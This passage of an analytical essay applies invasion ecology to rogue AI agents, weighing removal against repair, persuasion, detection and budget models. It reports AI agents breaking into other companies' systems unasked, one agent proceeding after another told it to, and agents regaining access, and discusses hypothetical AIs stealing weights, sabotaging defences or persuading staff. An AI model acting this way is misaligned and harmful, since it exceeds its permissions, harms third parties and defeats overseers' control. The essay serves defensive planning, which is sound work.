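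5. People therefore have to prevent such a system from existing, or make sure that the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the whole argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they expect a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, to pursue strange goals that nobody chose. They compare a war against it to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, they more mildly call countering or containing such systems "a dicey affair". If they are right, removal and repair would both fail. They therefore want an international treaty to stop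 any research that could produce a superintelligence.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the argument that a more capable AI would make its own openings. They agree that AI will keep becoming more capable but deny that it must therefore become more powerful, since people can limit what it can affect. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as a mail filter that can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

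Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mainly disputes the third step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he responds to a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. He accepts the scenario's pace of progress for the sake of argument, but objects that its leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is pessimistic about the third step because he doubts that people who had a trustworthy AI would do what was needed to stop an untrustworthy one.

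### Does attack or defence gain more from AI?

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end. If attackers alone had a superhuman tool for finding flaws, they could do a lot of damage for a while. Once developers have such tools too, they can check every program before releasing it and leave attackers little to find. He expects flaws to survive in programs where security matters less, and where the hard part is working out what people want the program to do. His evidence is a decline in flaws per thousand lines of carefully written code, but an AI research tool compiled it for him, so the evidence is weak.

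A simple calculation shows how AI could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its developers find and fix a share d of them before release, and an attacker independently finds a share a. The attacker can use only the flaws it found that the developers missed, which is 100 × a × (1 − d) on average.

| Share developers fix | Share attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
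|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 |
| 90% | 99% | 10 |

If both sides improve at the same pace, the attacker does better until each side finds half of the flaws, and worse after that. But the percentages are invented, and an attacker may need only one flaw. Even when both sides find 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw is left. Developers and attackers who use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, though, which helps the developers if they look first.

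Earlier tools followed roughly this course. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs to software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

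Events in 2026 partly support the optimists. AI helped defenders find the dangerous PHP flaw first, but attacks began before the patch was ready. The important figure in the table is therefore the share of flaws that developers find and fix with patches that reach people's machines. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or distributing the patches. It did not settle the PHP team's disagreements about how to fix the flaw, and it could not supply official patches for the old versions of PHP inside other companies' firewalls.

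The agents at OpenAI provide evidence for the pessimists, because they found unknown flaws at Hugging Face and in the package store without anyone asking them to. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so neither Hugging Face nor the maker of the package store could have checked its software with that model beforehand.

Defenders usually have an advantage because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking ability. A company that tests its software with a closed model therefore has a head start on criminals who use open-weight ones. A rogue AI that begins inside a leading developer reverses this advantage, because it has the better model from the start. No source draws this contrast, but it follows from who had which model in July, and it suggests that repair is weakest against the agents most likely to cause a catastrophe.

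Buterin concedes much of this. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and concludes that powerful AI should not stay in a few hands. Spreading it more widely would help defenders keep up, but it would also give a rogue AI population more models to run on. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models as a way to make society more resilient, but accept that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control.

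The attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November don't show whether a more capable AI would make its own openings, because the attackers didn't need new flaws while so many old ones were open.

So far, AI seems to help defenders most in software with skilled maintainers and automatic updates. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices have fewer of these advantages, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect them to be at real risk.

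### How much does a head start matter?

A defender who is always six months behind may be in a stable position or a hopeless one, depending on how AI improves. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps getting bigger.

Suppose ability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), which rises ever more steeply as time t approaches some date T. If a defender trails an attacker by a period L, the attacker is 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable. When L is six months, the attacker is 1.1 times as capable five years before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one month before. Nobody has a good unit for AI ability, and real progress can't follow this curve all the way to T. Still, the example shows why people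 who agree about today's six-month gap can disagree about whether it is safe.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies the available compute by 100. The group that made the discovery could use the extra compute to find the next improvements before anyone else.

Kokotajlo (2025), a main author of the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. He expects AI to be speeding up its own development by then. In a reply on the same page, Tom Davidson thought defenders would be fine with a six-month gap, because both a takeover and the defences against it need physical equipment that takes years to install.

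Davidson's point is a good one when an AI needs factories or robots. It applies less to attacks on computers, where the attacker doesn't have to build anything physical. The July agents took under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face program to control over several groups of servers. A defender six months behind could easily lose a network in that time, even if an AI would need much longer to take over the world.

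### Would people build the defences?

Buterin shows that strong defences are possible. Byrnes doubts whether anyone would put them in place, for reasons that do not depend on any technical claim about attack and defence. A defensive AI might need access to the computers of every power company and army to fix their flaws, but an army would be reckless to grant that access before it had good reason to trust the AI. The defensive AI would also have to obey the law and respect borders, while a rogue one could break into machines anywhere. If many groups can build dangerous AI, either all of them must be careful or the defences must be good enough to withstand an AI built by a careless group.

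Yudkowsky made a related complaint in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. He had not read Buterin's essay, but he asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. These delusions are a fair example of AI creating a human weakness before anyone had prepared a remedy. One slow response doesn't show that defenders will always be slow, but known flaws stay open on ordinary computers for years, which suggests that it was not unusual.

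Kapoor and Narayanan nearly agree with Byrnes. In their later essay, they blame weak investment in resilience on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas one executive order can restrict a company. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, because restrictions on AI would provide only a few months before similar models became widely available. Byrnes's doubt applies to that conclusion too, since a government that has neglected repair for decades may not improve in time. But the main alternative, a worldwide ban on superintelligence, would require even more cooperation, so the doubt also counts against it.

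*AI as Normal Technology* relies on companies reacting firmly to bad behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that breaks traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They expect its owner to shut it down and redesign it immediately, so an AI with such habits would never get control of anything important. OpenAI, however, kept using the same model after the first break-in and withdrew it only after the agents had attacked another company.

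Another difficulty is that the best defensive tools may come from the AI that people need to defend against. Abram Demski, replying to Kokotajlo, noted that all the leading AIs in the scenario are on the same side. They could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. Davidson suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, separately ask human experts for theirs, and be suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious, and that the AI could visibly fund many useful defences while neglecting the few that would stop it.

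The check would probably catch a clumsy saboteur, but it would work less well in fields where only the AI understands which projects matter. Repair in general would have the same problem if AI came to write most patches, because a company would need some independent way to test a patch before treating it as a repair.

### Persuasion

An agent doesn't have to find a flaw in a program if it can persuade an employee to let it in. How often this would work depends on whether AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible.

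*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that human experts were not close to the limit of persuasiveness.

It does not quite refute the prediction, though, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. By their standard, a better test would ask people to do something dangerous or plainly harmful to themselves.

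For computer security, however, that standard is too strict. An employee who resets a password for someone posing as a colleague believes he is helping, and a manager who approves a false invoice believes the company owes the money. Attackers rarely need victims to do something the victims see as against their own interests. The result therefore matters for defence even if the prediction holds, although an AI that triples donations would not necessarily triple the number of stolen passwords.

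Buterin would give people an AI of their own that checks messages and warns them about manipulation, so that a person facing a very persuasive AI would have a slightly less capable one on their side. He mentions a Taiwanese app that already checks messages for suspicious links and false rumours. Since universal adoption would take a long time, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers in important jobs. Kokotajlo objects that in the scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. That objection is decisive only if the checking AI has to be very capable, since a simple program that flags an unfamiliar payment address doesn't need to be loyal to be useful.

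Organisations can also make persuasion less useful by requiring several people to approve an important action, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND recommend in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* If an AI had a 30% chance of convincing each of three people, and they decided independently, it would have a 2.7% chance of convincing them all. It would also risk one of them reporting the attempt. The protection is weaker if the three talk to each other, trust the same forged document or routinely approve whatever the first person has signed.

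Persuasion could also prevent repairs. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix for months, even though nobody was trying to mislead it. An AI that wanted to keep the flaw open might have succeeded just by raising plausible objections. No agent is known to have done this, but it would be hard to detect because real reviewers routinely raise plausible objections.

AI systems may increasingly fill the roles that people play in these examples. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent told it to. A company that replaces a human approver with an AI agent should find out how easily other agents can persuade it to change its decisions.

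### Could any defence survive a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that security has to withstand every odd case a clever attacker might exploit, and that a superintelligence would find cases nobody had thought of. It could also think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves.

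Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence would have to obey physics and mathematics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to keep a message from a hostile AI. As the AI becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt stronger encryption. As a last resort they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text could equally be any message of that length, so no amount of intelligence can recover the right one.

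Encryption is a real limit, but it protects a message only in transit. An AI that controlled Alice's computer could read her words before she encrypted them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that such limits, though imperfect, would slow an attack and make it easier to notice, which would give people time to respond. A superintelligence might not need long, so the value of the delay depends on whether anyone has a response ready.

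Defences can also be combined. Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and simple immune boosters by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to an 18-fold reduction. Epidemiologists usually put the reproduction number of measles at 12 to 18, so the three measures would bring it down to 1 or a little below. But the multiplication assumes the measures don't overlap and the disease stays the same. Someone designing a disease could choose one that spreads through food or insects instead.

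Buterin thinks a good chance of partial failure might deter an already powerful AI from attacking, though he doesn't claim that humans would win such a conflict easily. This is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but an agent that expects its developer to delete it next week would have less reason to hold back.

Kraus doubts the book's assumption of a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to defeat humanity. If progress is more gradual, defenders can learn from smaller failures. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI of Sable's attacks. The July incident supports the first point, because it was a failure people could learn from. It weakens the second, because OpenAI did not learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the agents had lost access.

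Neither side can settle this by experiment, because no superintelligence exists to test. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most convincing for an AI far ahead of everything defenders have. It is much less convincing for the systems that will come before it, which are the first ones repairs must protect against.

### Pressures that outlast the agents

A more radical version of the passenger view treats the agents as largely replaceable. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if someone else takes the lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. It may be easier to persuade everyone to go elsewhere than to keep one person away.

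Critch's main story is about companies that automate to keep up with their competitors. In one version they replace managers first, and in another, engineers. Either way, companies that keep humans in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, until people depend on them and cannot stop them. These companies gradually use up resources that humans need to survive. Shutting down one company or one AI system would not help, because a competitor would take its place.

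If this is right, removing rogue agents treats only a symptom, and what matters is reducing the pressures that keep producing them. The events at OpenAI partly fit this view. A second model used what the first had left behind to gain administrator access. OpenAI's new safeguards also increase the computing needed for some of its training by about a fifth, so a rival that skips them can move faster. That competitive pressure would remain even after OpenAI had deleted every copy of the model that led the attack.

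The best reply is that competition alone does not explain the disaster in Critch's story. A company whose AI reliably served its owners could automate just as fully, trade just as hard and still spend its profits on what the owners wanted. In the story, training has given the companies opaque goals that no longer match human interests, so making the agents trustworthy would change the ending. Critch could answer that even well-behaved companies can ruin something they share, as fishing fleets do when each serves its owners and together they overfish the sea. That is true, but laws and agreements have sometimes prevented it, and they work better if the agents involved obey them.

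In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, different instructions and software could make models attack outside systems far less often, which also counts against the view that agents are interchangeable. Critch's theory seems better at explaining why companies keep leaving weaknesses unfixed than at predicting what a particular agent will do with them. He considers work on the agents and work on the pressures complementary and "arguably necessary".

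### When would a back-seat driver become a driver?

Of the three ecological roles, the back-seat driver best fits the most capable agents of 2026. OpenAI's agents started with weaknesses people had left, then caused further damage themselves. The agents that criminals ran in the autumn were closer to passengers.

Bauer's definition requires that the invader need or benefit from an earlier disruption. The July agents clearly benefited from one, but nobody knows whether they needed it, so the fit is not exact. If every password had been safe, they might still have found another way in, only more slowly.

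Researchers could test whether AI agents make their own openings by building two copies of a company's network and releasing the same agents into both. One copy would have the usual mistakes, and the other would have every known flaw patched, no leaked passwords and sensible settings. If the agents rarely got into the well-kept network, they would depend on earlier damage, and repair would be very valuable. If they got into both about equally often, they would be drivers, meaning they make their own openings. The experiments on AI worms and self-replication published in 2026 could not answer this question, because every target had a weakness that the researchers knew about.

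The result would also depend on the defenders. Smooth brome was a driver only where disturbance was lower. Similarly, an agent might be a driver in a small hospital but a back-seat driver in a bank that checks its software with an equally good AI. It would become a driver in general once it could open new ways into well-kept systems faster than their owners could close them. With PHP, closing one took ten weeks from the first report of a working attack. An agent that found one such flaw a month would outpace a team that slow, but not one that could issue and install a fix in a week.

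The clearest signs of such a change would be agents that regularly break into fully patched systems, get trained staff to approve things they should refuse, or keep access after a competent team has rebuilt the machines. The July agents at least partly did the first, since some of the flaws they used had no patch. They also regained access to OpenAI's package store after a rebuild, but that rebuild had left a route to the internet open.

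## How should a defender divide effort between removal and repair?

A defender with a limited budget needs to know whether the agents or the weaknesses cause most of the harm. An experiment could help answer this.

### A two-by-two test

Engineers could build four copies of a network, cut off from the internet. Two would keep the weaknesses that agents exploited in an earlier incident, and two would have them repaired. In each pair, one copy would receive the original agents and the other would receive replacements, such as agents running on another company's model, with the same task and instructions. The replacements would show whether the next agents to arrive would behave like the last ones. An empty network would be useless for comparison, because it would come to no harm however weak it was.

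Researchers would run each combination many times and count how often agents took control of machines they had no permission to use. The percentages below are invented.

| Original agents, weak systems | Original agents, repaired systems | Replaced agents, weak systems | Replaced agents, repaired systems | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 10% | 5% | The agents are drivers, so removal comes first |
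| 80% | 10% | 75% | 5% | The agents are passengers, so repair comes first |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 5% | The harm needs both causes, so the cheaper remedy will do |
| 80% | 45% | 45% | 10% | Each cause adds harm, so both remedies help |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 10% | Either cause is enough, so only both remedies together help |

Conservationists draw the same conclusion about passengers. *A Long-Term Experimental Case Study of the Ecological Effectiveness and Cost Effectiveness*, a study of bitou bush control in an Australian national park, advises managers to spend money on the underlying change instead of on removing the weed, for example by restoring the usual pattern of fire.

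OpenAI's experience in July 2026 looks most like the last row of the table, because neither a partial repair nor a change of model kept agents out. However, neither measure was a clean test.

### Lessons from fire ants

Ecologists have run a very similar experiment. *Testing effects of invasive fire ants and disturbance on ant communities* (Roeder and Resasco, 2021) describes nine sites in a South Carolina pine forest. At each site, the researchers left one plot alone, churned up the soil in another, poisoned the fire ants in a third, and did both in a fourth. Disturbing the soil had no effect on the other ants. Poisoning the fire ants reduced the number of other ant species by 42%, apparently because the poison killed those ants too. Fire ants in the surrounding forest may also have held the native species back. Anyone testing agents would face similar problems if, for instance, the tool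 that deleted the agents also disabled the network's security software.

Researchers also have to check that each treatment made the change it was meant to make. In a Florida experiment, the ecologists King and Tschinkel added and removed fire ant colonies and concluded that the ants had little effect on native species. Stuble (2013) argued that this conclusion did not follow because the experiment had failed to change the number of fire ants. Similarly, OpenAI's rebuilt package store still had a route to the internet, so a researcher who labelled it "repaired" would have wrongly concluded that repair does not work.

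A test can also be too short. In a separate experiment, the same two ecologists planted fire ant colonies in native forest, some of it freshly mown or ploughed. *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations* (Tschinkel and King, 2013) reports that six years after the last planting, the average number of colonies per plot had fallen from 10.6 to 2.3, about the same as in plots where they had planted none. On a nearby roadside, where maintenance kept disturbing the soil, they counted 27 colonies in 1985 and 29 in 2012.

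Nobody removed the ants from the forest plots, but once the ground had recovered, new colonies did not replace the ones that died. This is good evidence that changing the habitat can be enough, although the gain took years to appear. Rogue agents might also take time to respond. In the growth model, a population with an R of 0.8 after repair takes 35 days to halve, so a weekend test could easily miss the effect.

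### Testing after the damage

Investigators usually start work after an incident, when the agents have already changed the system. For example, agents might break into a sound network, steal its keys and leave back doors. If investigators then replaced those agents, the new ones could use the same back doors. The agents would look like passengers that only exploited existing openings, even though the original agents had made every one. Didham and colleagues gave the same warning about invaders that alter a habitat irreversibly.

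Engineers can avoid this problem on computers by restoring a copy of the network from before the break-in. In *Global Invader Impact Network (GIIN)*, a research protocol for invasive plants, ecologists compare an invaded plot, a cleared plot and one that was never invaded. The difference between the cleared plot and the uninvaded one shows what the invader left behind. An old backup could serve as the uninvaded plot if someone has kept it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after the attack on Hugging Face.

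However, restoring the network from a backup cannot undo what the agents have learned. A test that puts OpenAI's main model into a repaired network would therefore underestimate what the same repair could have achieved before training began.

### The invasion curve

A defender may diagnose the problem correctly but too late to use the best remedy. Land managers plot the area an invasive species occupies against time and call the result the invasion curve. It starts low, rises steeply and levels off when the species has filled the available habitat. *The Invasion Curve*, by Harvey and Mazzotti, uses it to divide management in south Florida into four stages. *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, a plan from the Australian state of Victoria, gives indicative economic returns for each stage. The AI column is an inference.

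| Stage | Example in Florida | Return on each dollar | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeping out the puff adder, a venomous snake | $100 | Guarding weights and isolating tests |
| Eradication | Removing giant African land snails soon after they arrive | $25 | Deleting every copy while there are few |
| Containment | Stopping tegu lizards from spreading further | $5–10 | Isolating infected networks |
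| Protection of assets | Living with Burmese pythons while defending valued places | $1–5 | Keeping hospitals and water supplies running |

The chance of eradicating weeds drops early in their spread. EPPO, a plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, cites eradication attempts in California. Eradication was almost always possible when the weeds covered less than a hectare. It succeeded in about 30% of cases between one and 100 hectares, and in about 25% between 100 and 1,000.

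The same thing could happen with software within weeks. Suppose a rogue AI population grows by 6% a day, as in the growth model's main example, and an emergency team can delete 20 copies a day on top of the usual removals. If the team starts when there are 100 copies, it finishes in about six days. If it starts 18 days later, when there are 300, it needs about 38 days. If it waits another five days, there are 400 copies and the population is adding 24 a day, so the team never catches up.

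Eradication also has to last. The Pacific Invasives Initiative's *Invasive Species Management Options* describes it as feasible essentially only on islands or behind pest-proof fences, where managers can keep the risk of reinvasion low. No similar barrier can contain an open-weight model. A more realistic aim may be what the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) calls "complete removal", which means clearing an area and then working continually to keep it clear. A bank could do this on its own network even if rogue agents survived elsewhere.

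### Noticing agents early

Removing rogue agents takes little effort only if someone notices them while they are few. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They consider traffic to companies that run models the most reliable place to look, because an agent that uses a hosted model has to contact one of a few providers every time it reasons. Public records of new servers and security certificates could reveal an agent that is copying itself, but the researchers rate this as hard without a regulator's access to private data. Activity around the clock is a weak sign because other software can easily produce it.

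Cloud companies and model providers hold the most useful data, but most of them are not looking for rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues want these companies to share data with independent monitors funded from outside the AI industry. The researchers had no confirmed case on which to test their methods, and they would lose their best source of data if an agent ran its own weights.

Monitors also need to agree on when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a five-level warning scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 covers consistent patterns across several systems, and level 5 means corrective measures no longer work. The scale would help officials compare reports, but it measures something different from the invasion curve. An agent might do serious harm while still on its developer's machines, where one command could stop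 it. A hundred copies doing no visible harm on strangers' servers might look less alarming but be much harder to remove.

### Two ways of breaking down a risk

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives a general method for dividing a budget between defences. It expresses the probability that a danger causes human extinction as c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e.

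Because the three numbers multiply, proportional changes matter more than absolute ones. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the total risk is 1%. Halving any of the three halves the risk. Taking ten percentage points off c also halves it, but taking ten points off g cuts it by only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which number defenders can halve most often with the money they have. A number close to 100% is often a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, little can stop it from becoming global, so the money should go on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

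The method also works for disasters short of extinction. For rogue AI, guarding model weights lowers c, both removal and patching lower g, and hand-operated pumps lower e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the first money spent on each defence to do the most good, so they would spread a large budget across all three. A small budget may run out before it makes sense to switch to a second defence.

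They leave out how one defence affects another. Disconnecting a network to hunt for agents can also stop patches from reaching its machines. But money spent on repair can make removal possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can cope with it.

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published in 2018) divides risk differently, into hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness in what it strikes, and exposure is the contact between them. A badly built house is vulnerable to earthquakes, but it is exposed only if it stands in an earthquake zone. Similarly, an Ollama server with no password is vulnerable, and connecting it to the internet exposes it. Removal reduces the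 hazard, while repair can reduce vulnerability or exposure.

Liu and colleagues think that research on existential risk concentrates too much on hazards. They also worry that politicians will choose a simple fix and neglect slower work. This could easily happen after a well-publicised raid on rogue agents. They classify vulnerabilities partly by whether the cause is omission, negligence or intention. Their examples of intention include flaws in infrastructure software that intelligence services know about and keep secret, so the software's owners cannot patch them. They accept that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability hardly matters, and Yudkowsky and Soares see superintelligence this way.

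Multiplying the three factors can undervalue repair against a rogue AI population, because the size of the hazard depends on the vulnerability. In the growth model, closing half of the openings makes each remaining host safer and also shrinks the population. This applies only to repairs that deny hosts to agents.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a defender has ten units of effort. Each unit spent on repair cuts v, the share of exploitable hosts, by 10%. Each unit spent on removal raises r, the share of copies that defenders remove per day, by 10%. The effects compound, so ten units of repair multiply v by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and ten units of removal multiply r by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The reproduction number R starts at 1.6.

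Putting all ten units into repair lowers R to about 0.56, compared with about 0.62 if they all go to removal. The difference is an artefact of using percentages, since cutting v by 10% has the same effect on R as raising r by 11%. Removal still shrinks the population about twice as fast, halving it every 7 days, compared with every 16 days for repair.

The choice matters much more if copies can also buy compute. If each copy starts p = 0.06 new copies a day on rented servers, R is 2.2 before the defender does anything. Putting all effort into repair now leaves R at about 1.16, so the population keeps growing, while putting it all into removal lowers R to about 0.85. With these numbers, the first unit of effort lowers R more through removal than through repair if more than one in eleven new copies starts on a rented server.

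These results assume that every unit of effort works equally well. Later units would probably achieve less, because the owners who are easiest to persuade patch first, and defenders first find the copies that are easiest to find. The last two columns of the table therefore assume diminishing returns. The first unit spent on a strategy changes v or r by 10%, the second by 9%, and so on down to 1% for the tenth.

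| How the defender spends ten units | R, constant returns | R, constant returns, bought compute | R, falling returns | R, falling returns, bought compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on repair | 0.56 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Five on each | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| All on removal | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.29 |

With falling returns, an even split clearly beats putting all the effort into either removal or repair, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would expect. If copies can also buy compute, no split of the ten units brings R below 1. The defender would need help from the companies that rent out servers. If those companies halved p, an even split would bring R to 0.92.

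The table doesn't show how long each unit lasts, and defenders have to keep repeating removal. If a unit of removal lasts one month and a unit of repair lasts a year, holding R down for a year takes 120 units of removal but only ten of repair. New flaws also make repairs less effective over time, so the real gap could be much smaller.

Removal occasionally lasts as well. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* describes how people trapped invasive rusty crayfish in a Wisconsin lake for eight years, until catches had fallen by more than 95%. Nearly 15 years after the trapping stopped, the crayfish were still scarce. But managers had also limited fishing for species that eat crayfish, and these predators may have kept the survivors' numbers low. A large clean-up of rogue agents might also last if it gave owners time to install monitoring that caught the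 few remaining copies.

The order of the work matters too. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and repairs that will halve v take 30 days to arrive. If defenders wait, they will face about 6,000 copies when the repairs take effect. If they double removal for those 30 days, they will face about 300. After that the population shrinks by about 2% a day in either case, so defenders who waited will take 150 days longer to reduce it to any given size. Gruetzemacher warns against stopping too soon, because lifting containment before eliminating the threat puts defenders back where they began.

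### Who can do which

No single defender controls all of these quantities, so most cannot choose freely between removal and repair.

| Defender | Removal | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Stop runs, refuse requests, cancel keys | Isolate tests, guard weights, fix tasks that reward break-ins |
| Cloud and model providers | Close servers and accounts | Set safe defaults, check customers |
| Owners of infrastructure | Disconnect and clean their own machines | Install patches, keep backups, practise manual operation |
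| Governments | Order seizures, coordinate across borders | Pay for shared software, disclose flaws they know about |

A developer can both remove rogue agents and repair weaknesses with little effort while its agents are still on its own machines. It should repair its training systems first, because a model can learn from weaknesses there to look for others. It also needs a tested way to stop every run.

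Cloud companies have the most influence over p, but online marketplaces for freelance work could help by cutting off the income agents use to pay rent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* suggests that these marketplaces ask for proof that a worker is human, which is one of the few measures that would reduce what agents earn from honest work. The same paper warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be effectively impossible, and that shutting the AI down would be much harder if it had spread to personal computers. Against such agents, defenders may have to rely mostly on repair.

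A hospital or water company has no authority over agents outside its network. Deleting the copies inside its network barely changes how many exist elsewhere, so it should spend most of its money on patches, backups and staff who can work without computers. It also needs a response team to call when agents get in, but several hospitals could share one.

Governments have the most options but usually the slowest procedures. Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for deliberate attacks by an AI. For accidents, such as many agents competing for a resource faster than people can follow, governments could set up automatic cut-offs now with fairly little political difficulty, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Against an AI that adapts to each countermeasure, officials would need a series of increasingly severe steps and would have to decide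 in advance who may authorise each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a response plan must remain usable during the disaster it covers, so instructions for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.
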